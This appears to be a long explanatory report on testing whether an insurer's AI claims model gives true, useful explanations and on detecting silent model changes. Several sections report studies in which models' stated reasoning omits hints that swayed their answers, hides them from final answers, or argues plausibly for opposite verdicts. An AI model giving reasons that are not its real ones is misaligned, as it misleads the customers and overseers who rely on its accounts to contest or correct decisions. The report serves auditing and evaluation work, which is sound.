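In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, require a lender that refuses an application to give the principal reasons or tell the applicant how to request them, as the consumer site Credit Plainly's *Adverse Action Notice* (2026) explains. The reasons must be specific. Under Regulation B, a lender can't say only that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score, and there is no exception for hard-to-interpret models.

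A true and specific reason for refusing credit can still hide unfair treatment. PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) reports a warning from the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, that rent and employment records can serve as proxies for unfair lending practices. For example, a model might refuse someone because of "insufficient rental history", a criterion that might also exclude one ethnic group far more often than others. Lenders therefore have to compare results across many applicants as well as check the reasons for individual refusals.

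From 1 January 2027, Colorado will also require banks to disclose their use of AI, show customers all the data used to refuse a loan or a new account, and let them correct mistakes, according to Crosman (2026) in *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*. The state has since adopted rules that define financial services to include loan servicing and debt collection, according to PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026). A customer who gets only the reasons for a refusal may never notice that one of them rests on another person's debt. Seeing the data can help her catch such errors, as well as a wrong address or an old debt, but she can't tell from 40 data fields alone which one decided the matter.

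### A procedure for finding gaps

To find gaps in its explanations, the insurer can start by listing the decisions that involve the model. For each decision, it records who should get an explanation, what the explanation must contain, when it is due, and whether a law or only the insurer's own policy requires it.

Next, someone tries to produce the explanation for a few real cases from what the system and its records contain. Asking the software supplier whether the tool is "explainable" is a poor substitute. The last step is to record whether each inadequate explanation is missing, late, impossible for its recipient to use, or not known to be true.

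| Decision or event | Person | What the person needs | What the insurer can produce now | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refused claim | Customer | Clause, facts, evidence that would change the result, route of appeal | A letter with a paragraph copied from the model | Truth unknown; no mention of useful evidence |
| Recommendation on the screen | Handler | A warning, before she decides, if this one is likely to be wrong | "Refuse", with a justification | Warning missing; justification argues one side |
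| Error found in an audit | Engineer | Full input, version and settings, and a way to rerun the claim | The claim and the verdict | Prompt and fetched documents missing |
| One month's decisions | Auditor | Proof that the approved version ran and that people made the decisions | Names, decisions and times | No evidence that anyone checked the file |
| Extending the tool to a new type of claim | Head of claims | Error rates by type of claim, and known limits | An overall error rate of 8% | Too general to use |

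The shortfalls differ greatly in how hard they are to fix. The engineer mostly needs more logging, and the head of claims needs auditors to sort results they already have. The customer mainly needs a reason that she can check against her policy and contest. The handler can write one without the experiments on the model that it would take to find out what really produced its output.

Suppose the insurer refuses 2,000 claims a month and handlers spend three minutes on each letter, citing the clause and the evidence in their own words. That takes 100 hours a month, or four hours for each of the 25 handlers. A handler who has already seen "refuse" may still look for a clause that supports it and sincerely believe she found it unaided. People also give plausible reasons that were not their real ones. Even so, the customer can compare the letter with the plumber's report, and a handler who has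 to cite the report is more likely to open it.

Such a letter should also say that a model gave advice, since otherwise the insurer conceals part of how it reached the decision. If the GDPR right applies, the handler's reason alone is probably not enough, because the Court's ruling concerns how the automated procedure used the person's data. If the insurer cannot provide an explanation that the law requires, it should stop using the model for that decision or replace it with one it can explain.

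### Whether people need explanations or better tests

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues for starting with models whose workings a person can follow from input to result, such as a short list of rules. Her best argument is that a separate explanation of a complicated model must be wrong somewhere, because if it matched the model in every case, it could replace the model. An explanation that matches in 90% of cases is wrong in the other 10%, and the person reading it can't tell whether their case is one of them.

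Rudin also disputes that interpretable models must be less accurate. A few rules based on age, sex and previous offences predicted whether defendants would be re-arrested about as well as COMPAS, a commercial tool that uses far more information. This is strong evidence that interpretable models can match complex ones on tables of meaningful data, such as ages and numbers of offences. The evidence is weaker for the insurer, whose claims arrive as letters, photographs and plumbers' reports that a short list of rules cannot process.

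A mixed design could answer much of this objection. The language model would only fill in a few fields, such as "type of leak: slow", and quote the sentence that supports each one. A written rule would turn the fields into a recommendation. The model could still misread the burst pipe, but the handler would see the mistake as one wrong field beside a quotation. Suppose this design raises the error rate from 8% to 9%, while handlers' catch rate rises from 35% to 60%. Handlers would then accept 360 wrong recommendations a month instead of 520. The insurer can test this by running both designs on the same settled claims.

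In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the philosopher Alex John London argues the opposite, that careful testing of accuracy and reliability matters more than explanation. Doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone understood how it relieves pain, and they were right to, because it worked. Other treatments had convincing theories behind them but turned out to be useless or harmful. The argument is strong in the insurer's case. If an opaque model were wrong on 2% of claims and an interpretable one on 8%, requiring the interpretable model would mean 600 more wrong recommendations a month.

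The comparison with medicines has limits. A drug trial tracks what happens to patients, while the insurer may never learn that a claim it refused was valid. Aspirin tablets also keep the same ingredient, whereas a provider can replace a hosted model overnight, so that the old test results describe a model no longer in use. London's supporters can fairly reply that both problems call for more testing, and that a false explanation would not help with either.

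Test results are a better guide than explanations when an insurer chooses between models or a claims handler decides how far to trust one. They are less useful to a customer appealing a refusal, because she is asking about a single claim. If the insurer handles 10,000 claims a month, a model that is wrong on 1% of them makes 100 wrong recommendations. If the insurer followed one of these and refused a valid claim for a burst pipe, the model's overall accuracy would not help the customer prove that the pipe had burst.

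## Testing whether an explanation is true and useful

The customer with the burst pipe has a letter that blames gradual leakage, but nobody at the insurer can look up whether that is why the model recommended refusing the claim. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) points out that there is no known true explanation to compare the letter with. Testers therefore change something, such as the claim file, and check whether the model then behaves as the explanation implies. Finding out whether the explanation helps anyone make a better decision requires a separate experiment with people.

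### How the main kinds of explanation are made

Feature attribution gives each part of the input a number for its share in the result. A well-known version uses Shapley values, which game theorists devised for dividing a joint payoff among the members of a team. For feature i out of n features:

φ(i) = sum over all S of [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

Here S is any group of features without i, |S| is the number of features in it, and v(S) is the model's score when it is given only that group. The exclamation mark means factorial, so 3! is 3 × 2 × 1. The last bracket is how much feature i adds to that score. The weights make the result an average over every order in which the features could be added.

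Suppose the model's score for "approve" is 0.2 with neither the plumber's report nor a photograph, 0.5 with the report alone, 0.3 with the photograph alone and 0.8 with both. The report adds 0.3 if the model gets it first and 0.5 if the model gets it second, so its credit is the average, 0.4. The photograph adds 0.1 or 0.3, so its credit is 0.2. These credits add up to the whole rise from 0.2 to 0.8, but they don't show that the documents raise the score more together than they do separately. Alone, the report adds 0.3 and the photograph adds 0.1, and the remaining 0.2 appears only when the model has both.

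The tester also has to decide whether "without the report" means deleting the report, blanking it out or swapping in a typical one, and each choice can give a different score. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) shows that an important feature can become irrelevant when the tester picks another baseline value. Testing every group of features also takes a lot of computation, since 20 features form more than a million groups. SHAP, a popular tool, therefore usually estimates the values from a sample. Another tool, LIME, makes many small changes to the input and fits a simple formula to the model's responses. Other methods calculate sensitivity from the model's internals, which the insurer can't see because it rents the model.

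A counterfactual states what change would have led to a different result, for example "we would have approved your claim if you had attached the invoice". Software can search for such a change by trying many, or the insurer can ask the model, which is riskier. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) found that models tended to name changes so large that they obviously altered the result, and had trouble naming small changes that would also alter it.

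A model can also cite sources, such as a policy clause that the software fetched for it. A citation lets the reader check a statement, but it is poor evidence of where the statement came from. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) describes work by van Dort and Heuss, who looked inside a model that answers from fetched documents and found that the decision to attach a citation was separable from whether the statement came from the cited passage.

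The last kind is the model's stated reasoning, given either before the answer as a step-by-step "chain of thought" or afterwards as a justification. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports that nine of 16 people who used ChatGPT believed its explanations were at least partly true accounts of how it reached its answers, though they may not be.

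### Changing the input, the model or the method

If an attribution ranks the plumber's report first, the tester should remove the report and run the claim again, then do the same with a passage of equal length that the attribution ranks low. If removing the top-ranked item changes the verdict on 30 of 50 claims and removing the other passage changes it on four, the attribution is informative about which text affects the verdict. If the counts are 30 and 27, the model is probably reacting to any gap in the file.

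A verdict that stays the same is harder to interpret. When the invoice and the plumber's report both contain the word "burst", removing either may change nothing even though the model used both, so the tester should also remove them together. An incomplete file may also be unlike anything the model normally receives. One remedy, "remove and retrain", takes the top-ranked features out of the training data and trains the model again. But people often need explanations for models they have no access to, as *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) notes.

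Another test replaces the model's learned settings with random numbers and checks whether the explanation changes. An explanation that barely changes can't depend on what the model had learned, and may only be picking out conspicuous parts of the input. Passing is weak evidence that an explanation is right, because it can change and still be wrong. Only the provider could run this test on the claims model. The insurer could try a rough substitute for written reasons by telling the model that it recommended approving the burst-pipe claim and asking why. If the model argues for approval in equal detail, the detail in the original letter is no evidence that the letter is true.

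Comparing methods with each other seems easier, but the results are awkward. Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly used such tools. Of these, 21 (84%) had often found that two methods disagreed about the same prediction. The researchers then measured disagreement in several ways, the simplest of which is:

Feature agreement = features in both top-k lists ÷ k

If one method's top three inputs are the report, the date and the amount, and another's are the report, the photograph and the customer's letter, they share one input out of three, so their agreement is 1/3. Tests of six methods on four datasets confirmed that the methods often disagree. When the researchers showed 24 data scientists conflicting explanations, 86% of the responses relied on an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or gave no way to decide.

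*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) later proposed training models so that the methods agree, but two methods can agree on the wrong feature. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) is more useful. It attributes much of the reported disagreement to methods that calculate different quantities. It recommends checking first that both methods explain the same output and divide the input into features of the same size, and then how each treats missing features. It also cites a proof that no attribution method can have every desirable property, so some disagreement will remain. The insurer should run one method twice with the same settings before it compares two methods. If the order of the features changes between runs, the method is unstable and there is little point in comparing it with another.

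### Checking whether a citation supports the claim

A citation can point to the wrong document, to the wrong passage in the right document, or to the right passage with a statement that goes beyond it. *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation* (2026) scores these errors separately. *InsightRAG* (2026) has a scale for the third error: the source supports every material part of the statement, supports only some of it or a weaker version, or doesn't support it. Its headline rate counts partial support as support, which would be a mistake for the insurer. For example, a clause that excludes slow leaks partially supports the statement "The policy excludes leaks", but whether the claim is covered depends on the missing word "slow".

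The check has to cover the facts of the case as well as the clause. The burst-pipe letter quotes the clause correctly but says the leak was slow, which the plumber's report contradicts.

Audits of earlier systems found many bad citations. *Verified Misguidance* (2026) cites one in which sources fully supported only 51.5% of the cited statements. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* summarises a 2025 study of seven models by Wu and colleagues, in which 50% to 90% of responses were not fully supported by the sources they cited. Even for GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of individual statements had no support. The rate for statements is the better guide, because a response with ten statements fails if any one of them does. Today's models may do much better or worse on insurance policies, and the insurer can find out by checking a hundred letters.

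A second language model can do some of the checking, but even strong models find it hard to judge whether evidence supports a claim. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) therefore advises treating any single automatic verdict as uncertain. Before relying on an automatic checker, the insurer should have people label a sample and see how often the checker agrees with them.

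### Planting a hint in the question

A tester can check a model's stated reasoning by changing one detail of the input. In an example from *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026), a model reads that Jordan stayed late to finish a colleague's report and judges this generous. When the tester inserts the word "secretly", the judgment changes. A faithful explanation of the new judgment mentions the secrecy. If the judgment had stayed the same, a faithful explanation would not have given the secrecy as a reason.

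In 2023, Turpin and colleagues showed that features in the prompt, such as a suggested answer, could sway a model's choice without appearing in its chain of thought. In 2025, Chen and colleagues added six kinds of hint to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's reasoning did so 39% of the time.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) extended the test to 12 reasoning models, nearly all of which anyone can download. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and then again with each of the six hints, which always pointed to a wrong option. Young counted a hint as influential if the model switched to the hinted option, which happened 10,276 times.

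Faithfulness rate = influenced answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint ÷ all influenced answers

The rate was 69.7% overall and ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% between models. Models mentioned a supposedly stolen answer key in 79.4% of the cases where it influenced their answer, an expert's opinion in 53.9%, and a claim that they had given the same answer before in 35.5%. The figure for expert opinions matters most to the insurer because claim files contain many opinions from brokers, builders and earlier handlers.

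These rates depend heavily on the test. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's version and 39% in Chen and colleagues'. Young suggests the scores differ because the hints were more explicit, the hosted model may have changed, and the judges applied different standards. Even on identical responses, one automatic judge gave an overall rate of 69.7% and another procedure gave 82.6%. The insurer could reasonably use such a test to compare two models under the same conditions, but it should not copy a published percentage into its risk register.

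Young also searched the private reasoning and the final answers separately for words that referred to the hint, and found them in about 87.5% of the reasoning and 28.6% of the answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and zero. Young interprets this gap as suppression, although a short answer leaves out most of the reasoning anyway. Either way, the customer's letter contains text from the answer. Several providers now show only a summary of the reasoning, so the insurer may never see the part where the influence is most likely to appear.

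The position of the hint also matters. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, tested 15 downloadable models, including large recent ones such as DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6. They gave the models clues to a user's preferences, for example on politics, and checked whether the reasoning recorded a decision to tailor the answer. The clue was either in the user's message or in material that a tool returned. It was also either a plain summary or a raw document, such as an email chain, from which the model had to infer the preference. They report:

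Unrecorded influence = share of answers that follow the clue × (1 − share of those whose reasoning records the decision)

If half the answers follow the clue and the reasoning records this in 60% of those, then 20% of all answers (0.5 × 0.4) follow the clue without a record of it in the reasoning. All 15 models recorded the decision to follow the clue less often when it came from a tool than when it came from a message, and less often when it was in a raw document. The gap between message and tool ranged from 8 to 77 percentage points. Instructing the models to name their sources narrowed this gap for only seven of them, and telling them that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably help.

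This is the most relevant of the hint experiments for the insurer because the claims model works almost entirely from attached documents. Putting the hint in the handler's question would probably make the model look more open than it is in daily use, so the insurer should hide the hint where a real one would be, for example in a forwarded email in which a broker calls the customer a serial complainer.

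A low score on a hint test doesn't prove that the reasoning is false. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that a short text has to leave things out, which doesn't make it untrue. In some models, more than half of the reasoning that failed the hint test passed other tests of faithfulness. With more computation, models mentioned the hint up to 90% of the time in some settings. This is a good reason not to call every omission a lie. But omissions still matter in a refusal letter, because a customer who doesn't learn that the broker's remark decided her claim can't contest it.

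A high score is also limited, because it covers only the influences that the tester thought to plant. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found unfaithful reasoning without any hints, for example by asking logically opposite questions. The insurer could ask "was this leak slow?" and, in a fresh session, "was this leak sudden?" If the model answers yes to both and gives a plausible reason each time, at least one of those reasons can't be what determined its answer.

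### Supplying what the model said was missing

The reason given for a refusal is often that something is missing, such as an invoice. *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?* (Rastogi, 2026) tested such reasons by supplying the missing fact. Small open models chose between short profiles of films or people and explained what was missing from one they had rejected. Rastogi added a sentence with that fact to the rejected profile and asked again. In a control run, the added sentence was irrelevant but about as long.

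About 32% of the specific complaints were wrong because the profile already contained the fact, which a tester can check without running the model again. The results for the genuine gaps were mixed. In one set of three models, adding the missing fact shifted the choice more than adding the irrelevant sentence did, with an odds ratio of 3.57 and a wide interval of 1.54 to 8.26. Three other models showed no clear effect, and neither did the original three when they had six profiles to choose from. The irrelevant sentence also had more effect in the profile named in the complaint than in one the model hadn't mentioned. Without the irrelevant sentence as a control, a tester might attribute a change to the missing fact when any added text would have caused it.

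Some tests edit the explanation instead of the file. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) describes a method in which the model rewrites its reasons to support the other answer, then decides again given the new text. If the answer flips, the original explanation counts as faithful. This standard seems generous, because a model that follows whatever text it has just read would pass even if its original reasons had played no part in its first answer.

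### Predicting the next decision

An explanation that states the model's real criteria should help someone predict what the model will do with a similar case. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) built a test on this principle in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. A model answered a question about a case, such as whether an employee was likely to leave, and explained its answer. Five other models then predicted the first model's answer on a real case that differed in one or two respects, first without the explanation and then with it.

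Normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If predictions are right 80% of the time without the explanation and 85% with it, the explanation has removed a quarter of the errors, a gain of 0.25. Across 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and versions of Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, gains ranged from 0.11 to 0.37. A model's own explanations helped more than explanations written by other models that had given the same answer, even when those models were stronger. This suggests that the gain doesn't come merely from reading any sensible text about the case.

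This is the best evidence that stated reasons contain some truth, and the short descriptions of people and patients it is based on are fairly similar to insurance claims. Still, between 5% and 15% of the explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one example, GPT-5.2 let a car continue towards four men instead of swerving into four women, and cited a principle of not intervening. When the researchers swapped the sexes, so that the car was heading towards the women, it swerved into the men. If the insurer's rate were 7%, about 140 of its 2,000 monthly refusal letters would seriously mislead anyone who tried to work out what would change the decision.

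Mayne and colleagues also argue that hint tests become less useful as models stop following hints. That may be true of crude hints at wrong answers, but in Gema and colleagues' experiment the answers followed the planted preference about half the time. The insurer therefore has good reason to use both kinds of test.

### Whether explanations help people decide

An explanation can be true without helping the handler catch errors. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), Bansal and colleagues had people judge two sets of product reviews and answer the law-school questions that Guo and colleagues later reanalysed. For beer reviews, people were right 89% of the time when they saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and 88% when they also saw which words had influenced it. Explanations made people more likely to agree with the AI whether or not it was right, and on two of the three tasks,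 explaining the AI's preferred answer made people less accurate when the AI was wrong.

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos et al. (2022) asked 340 people to find the exit of a maze with help from an AI that was right 80% of the time. Half also saw the AI's route drawn on the maze. The drawing made no clear difference in small and medium mazes, but it reduced overreliance in the largest ones. Vasconcelos et al. argue that solving a large maze takes effort, so people accept the AI's answer unless checking it becomes much easier. The drawing makes checking easier because a route that runs through a wall is easy to spot.

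Wrong answers were easy to spot in the experiment because each came with a visibly impossible route. A language model's paragraph about gradual leakage gives no such visible sign when it is wrong. The closest the insurer can come is to show the field "type of leak: slow" beside the plumber's own sentence for comparison.

Newer experiments with language models fit this account fairly well. Kim and colleagues asked 308 people difficult factual questions and showed them a model's prepared answers, with or without an explanation and links to sources.

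| What people saw | People right when the model was right | People right when the model was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 21.8% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 31.8% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 23.1% |

Sources alone protected people best against wrong answers, but adding an explanation can make people right more often overall. If a model is wrong 8% of the time, these figures imply that people would answer about 75% of questions correctly with both an explanation and sources, and 70% with sources alone. Sources alone would do better only if the model were wrong on more than about 43% of questions. The researchers chose questions that most people get wrong unaided, but handlers know their subject better, so a persuasive explanation can do them more harm.

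Of the 308 people, 189 never clicked on a source. The links were real and mostly relevant, but the audits above suggest the insurer can't assume its links will be. The insurer should show the handler the quoted sentence instead of a link. It could also have software flag explanations that contradict themselves. People agreed with 69.7% of wrong answers when the explanations were inconsistent, and 83.3% when they were consistent.

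*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that the benefit of explanations depends on the task. In one study, 27 people solved visual puzzles in stages. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% when they saw the AI's answer. An explanation then raised their confidence but not their accuracy, which was 48.8%. In another study, 80 people answered law-school questions with an AI that was wrong on four out of ten. Those who saw a language model's explanation got 72.5% right, compared with 48.5% for those who saw only its answer. They also corrected more of its errors, though still fewer than half (47.5%, compared with 27.5%).

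With only 20 people in each group, these figures are imprecise. The contrast makes sense, however, if what matters is how easily a reader can check the explanation. A reader can compare an argument about a short text with the text itself, whereas a verbal account of a visual pattern takes work to follow. Claims are in between, because the policy and the plumber's report are available but long.

Showing handlers similar past cases may be more useful than giving them reasons. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes experiments by Chen and colleagues in which similar examples were the only kind of explanation that improved people's overall performance, while highlighting the important features did not. The insurer could show handlers two similar claims that auditors have already settled, one approved and one refused. Asking handlers which display they find convincing would be a poor way to choose,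 because in *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), greater trust and agreement went together with detecting fewer of the flaws in a model's reasoning.

### A protocol for the insurer

The auditors take 100 settled claims that the model recommends refusing, and use the same version, prompt and settings as in live work. They first run each claim five times unchanged. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) warns that both answers and explanations can vary between runs, so a single run proves little. It also notes that asking for an explanation can make a model less accurate, so the auditors should compare error rates with and without the request.

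The pass marks below are starting points that the insurer can tighten. No law or standard sets them.

| Test | What the auditors do | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Stability | Run each claim five times | Same verdict every time on at least 95 of 100 claims |
| Missing evidence | Check that the file really lacks what the reason says is missing, then add it; in a control run, add an irrelevant page of equal length | No false complaints; verdict changes on at least 80% of claims with the evidence and at most 5% with the irrelevant page |
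| Hidden influence | Add a remark that should not count to an attached document | Verdict changes on at most two of 100 claims, and the reason mentions the remark each time |
| Citations | Two people compare every statement in the letters with its source | Full support for every statement that decides a claim, and for 95% of the rest |
| Use by handlers | Show the explanation to a random half of the handlers in the 200-claim test | Fewer wrong decisions in total, by more than chance would explain |

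Testers should exclude claims that fail the stability test from the tests that add material, because the verdicts may change even if nothing is added, but they should still report those claims. If the model refuses a claim in three runs out of five, any letter that gives a firm reason for the refusal omits the role of chance.

The mark for missing evidence is below 100% because a claim can have a second defect that an invoice doesn't fix. A letter saying that an invoice would have changed the recommendation has to meet a higher standard, so before sending one, the insurer should add a sample invoice to that customer's file and run the claim again. For 2,000 refusals a month, this means a few thousand extra runs, which software can do overnight. Even then, the letter should say only that an invoice could change the decision, since the real invoice may show something unexpected and a handler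 still has to decide.

If the broker's remark changes the verdict in the hidden-influence test, the model has a fault even if its reason mentions the remark, because the broker's opinion should not have counted. A letter that honestly disclosed the influence would still leave the customer unfairly treated. Even if none of 100 tested claims changes verdict, the true rate of changed verdicts could still be about 3%, or 300 of the month's 10,000 claims.

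Suppose that in the handlers' test, people who see the explanation accept 80% of wrong recommendations and overrule 3% of right ones, compared with 70% and about 6% in the earlier test. Wrong decisions would fall from 1,135 to 916 a month, so the explanation would pass, even though people would accept 80 more wrong recommendations a month.

If the model's explanations fail the tests for truth, the owner of the refusal letters should remove them from the letters, and the head of claims should remove them from the handlers' screens. Handlers can still write their own reasons from the policy and the evidence. An explanation that passes those tests but doesn't help handlers can stay in the audit file, where an engineer may need it.

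## Finding out that a model has changed

All of these tests show how the model behaved when the auditors tested it, and the provider may have changed it since. The insurer can look for changes by comparing current output with output it saved earlier, but it has to allow for output that varies even when the model hasn't changed.

### What can change behind the same name

The insurer's software requests a model by name at a fixed web address, called an endpoint. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) points out that providers update the weights (the numbers a model learned in training), the safety rules and the serving system without changing the endpoint. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) adds that a provider might, without saying so, serve a compressed version to save money or a lighter model at busy times. A company that resells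 access to the model can do the same, and the insurer's own staff can change the prompt.

| What changes | Who can change it | What the insurer might notice |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Provider | Different verdicts on some kinds of claim |
| Safety settings | Provider | The model declines to discuss an injury |
| System prompt | Provider or insurer | Shorter reasons, or a new habit of refusing doubtful claims |
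| Numerical precision (fewer digits per weight, which is cheaper to run) | Provider or reseller | A few changed verdicts with no clear pattern |
| Routing of requests to servers | Provider or reseller | Worse answers to some requests and normal answers to the rest |
| Serving software or hardware | Provider or reseller | Stray characters or out-of-place words |
| Default settings, such as how long the model reasons | Provider or insurer | Faster but weaker answers |

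The insurer can rule out data drift as the cause of a difference by sending the same saved claims each time.

Random variation is harder to exclude. A model normally picks each word partly at random, and its calculations also have small unintended variations. According to Chauvin and colleagues, one reason is that servers process many customers' requests together, and the other requests in the batch affect the result. Successive requests may also go to different hardware.

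The insurer can measure this variation by running the same inputs twice on the same version. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) did this in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* with 1,506 opinion-poll questions. Two runs of the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5 gave different answers to 2.8% of the questions, and two runs of the June version differed on 7.0%. Between March and June, 27% of the answers changed, far more than chance would explain.

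### Changes that users noticed

For the best-known result from the same study, Chen and colleagues asked the March and June versions of GPT-4 to solve 50 easy programming problems and return only the code. The share of answers that ran as delivered and passed the tests fell from 52% to 10%.

Much of that fall came from a change in formatting. The June version put quotation marks around its code that web pages use to display code but that stop it from running. *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, an essay on the study's first version, objected that the study hadn't checked whether the code was correct. When Chen and colleagues later removed the extra text, the June version passed 70% of the tests and the March version still passed 52%. The code had improved, but software that ran it unedited would have failed far more often. The insurer could have the same problem if its claims software expects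 the whole answer to be "refuse" and an updated model starts to write "Recommendation: refuse".

The essay also criticised a test of whether the models could tell if a number was prime. Every number in the first version of the test was prime, so a model that always answered "yes" would have scored 100%. Chen and colleagues added 500 composite numbers, and GPT-4's accuracy still fell between versions, from 84.0% to 51.1%, because the June version called nearly everything composite. The essay had found that both versions were guessing, but it used composites with no factor below 30. Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random, and more than half of random composites are even and therefore easy to recognise.

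The essay distinguishes what a model is capable of from how it behaves given a particular prompt, and argues that the study showed a change only in behaviour. This seems largely right, but the change is still a problem for a deployer whose software depends on that behaviour. A more important limit is that Chen and colleagues compared two dated versions that OpenAI offered separately. Chishti and colleagues wrongly cite the fall to 10% as having happened without a version change. The study is strong evidence that a model can change a great deal in three months, but not that OpenAI changed one secretly.

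Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes changes that neither customers nor the provider expected. On 5 August 2025, a fault began to send about 0.8% of requests for the model Claude Sonnet 4 to servers meant for very long texts. A routine change on 29 August increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour on 31 August. A second fault sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. A third, in the software that translates the model's code for the chips, could remove the most probable next word from consideration.

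Anthropic's own evaluations missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Users complained, but their reports conflicted. The routing was "sticky", so a user whose request went to the wrong server would probably have follow-up requests sent there too, while other users had no trouble. The three faults also affected different models and platforms at different rates.

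The insurer's monthly audit would probably have missed the routing fault too. If the fault affected 0.8% of claims, that would be 80 in 10,000, and a random sample of 200 files would contain one or two of them. Even if 16% of claims went to the wrong servers all month and the error rate on those rose from 8% to 20%, the overall error rate would be 9.9%, below the insurer's threshold of 12%.

Changing the system prompt can alter a model's behaviour even if its weights stay the same. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, made statements on X about alleged violence against white people in South Africa. The Decoder (2025) reports that xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" of the system prompt on 14 May, and that it had given the same explanation for an incident in February. IT-Online quotes xAI as saying that the change "directed Grok to provide a specific response on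 a political topic". Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that whoever made the change got around the review process. xAI promised to publish its prompts, add checks and set up a round-the-clock team for problems that automated systems miss. Chauvin and colleagues count three such incidents in 2025, two blamed on rogue employees and one on a bad update.

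A similar case in 2026 affected Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces complaints to three changes in the software around the model. On 4 March, the company lowered the default reasoning effort, so the model thought for less time before answering. A bug introduced on 26 March kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning from some conversations. On 16 April, Anthropic added an instruction to keep answers short, after several weeks of testing showed no loss of quality. It later ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop, and removed the instruction on 20 April.

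None of this affected customers who sent requests directly to the model, so a company that tested the model directly while its staff worked in Claude Code would have found nothing wrong. The insurer should therefore send some of its test claims through the whole system that handlers use, including its own prompt and the software that fetches policies.

Random variation can easily look like a hidden update. Chishti and colleagues report that a database function written by Claude Sonnet 4 passed all their tests one day and failed one the next, and they suspect a silent change. But they ran each prompt only three to five times, and some identical prompts passed in one run and failed in another, so a single failure is weak evidence of a change.

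### Comparing two samples

A two-sample test can distinguish a real change in the model from chance variation in its outputs. The insurer saves a set of outputs from the approved model, later collects a second set with the same inputs, and measures how far apart the two sets are. It then calculates the p-value, which is the probability that two sets from an unchanged model would be at least that far apart. The insurer raises an alarm if the p-value is below a level chosen in advance, such as 1%. That level is the chance of a false alarm in each test. The test's power is its chance of raising an alarm when the model has changed.

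Such a test doesn't require knowing the right decision on any claim, so the insurer can run it every hour without waiting for auditors. But it only detects a difference, which may be an improvement.

Short verdicts give the test little information. Suppose the approved model recommended refusing a borderline claim in 30 out of 50 runs, and today it does so in 41 out of 50. Chance alone would produce a gap this large about 3% of the time, so a test at the 1% level would not flag a change, even after 100 requests. If the provider also returned the probability behind each verdict, a handful of requests might be enough to show that the probability of recommending refusal had risen from 0.60 to 0.82.

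### Tracking log probabilities

Before a language model writes a token (a word or part of a word), it calculates a probability for every token it could write next. Some providers return the logarithms of the highest few, usually between 5 and 20. Chauvin and colleagues use these numbers in their test. Their software sends the letter "x", requests a one-token reply, and records the log probabilities. It does this N times in each of the two periods it is comparing.

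The lists don't always contain the same tokens. If a token is missing from one list, the software gives it the lowest value in that list, because its true value can't be higher. It then averages each token's log probability over the N replies from each period and calculates:

S = average over all tokens of |earlier mean − later mean|

Suppose only two tokens appear. The first token's mean goes from −0.50 in the earlier period to −0.62 in the later one, and the second's goes from −1.20 to −1.00. The absolute differences are 0.12 and 0.20, so S is 0.16.

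To find out whether 0.16 is unusually large, the software pools all 2N replies, divides them at random into two groups of N, and calculates S again. If the model has not changed, it makes no difference which period a reply came from, so the real S should look like the shuffled ones. After many shuffles:

p = shuffles with S at least as large as the real S ÷ all shuffles

If 4 shuffles out of 1,000 give 0.16 or more, p is 0.004, and a test at the 1% level raises an alarm.

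Prompting a model with just the letter "x" can reveal a change in how it handles insurance claims. Further training usually changes all of a model's weights a little, which slightly alters its output even on unrelated inputs. Longer prompts worked only marginally better in the experiments.

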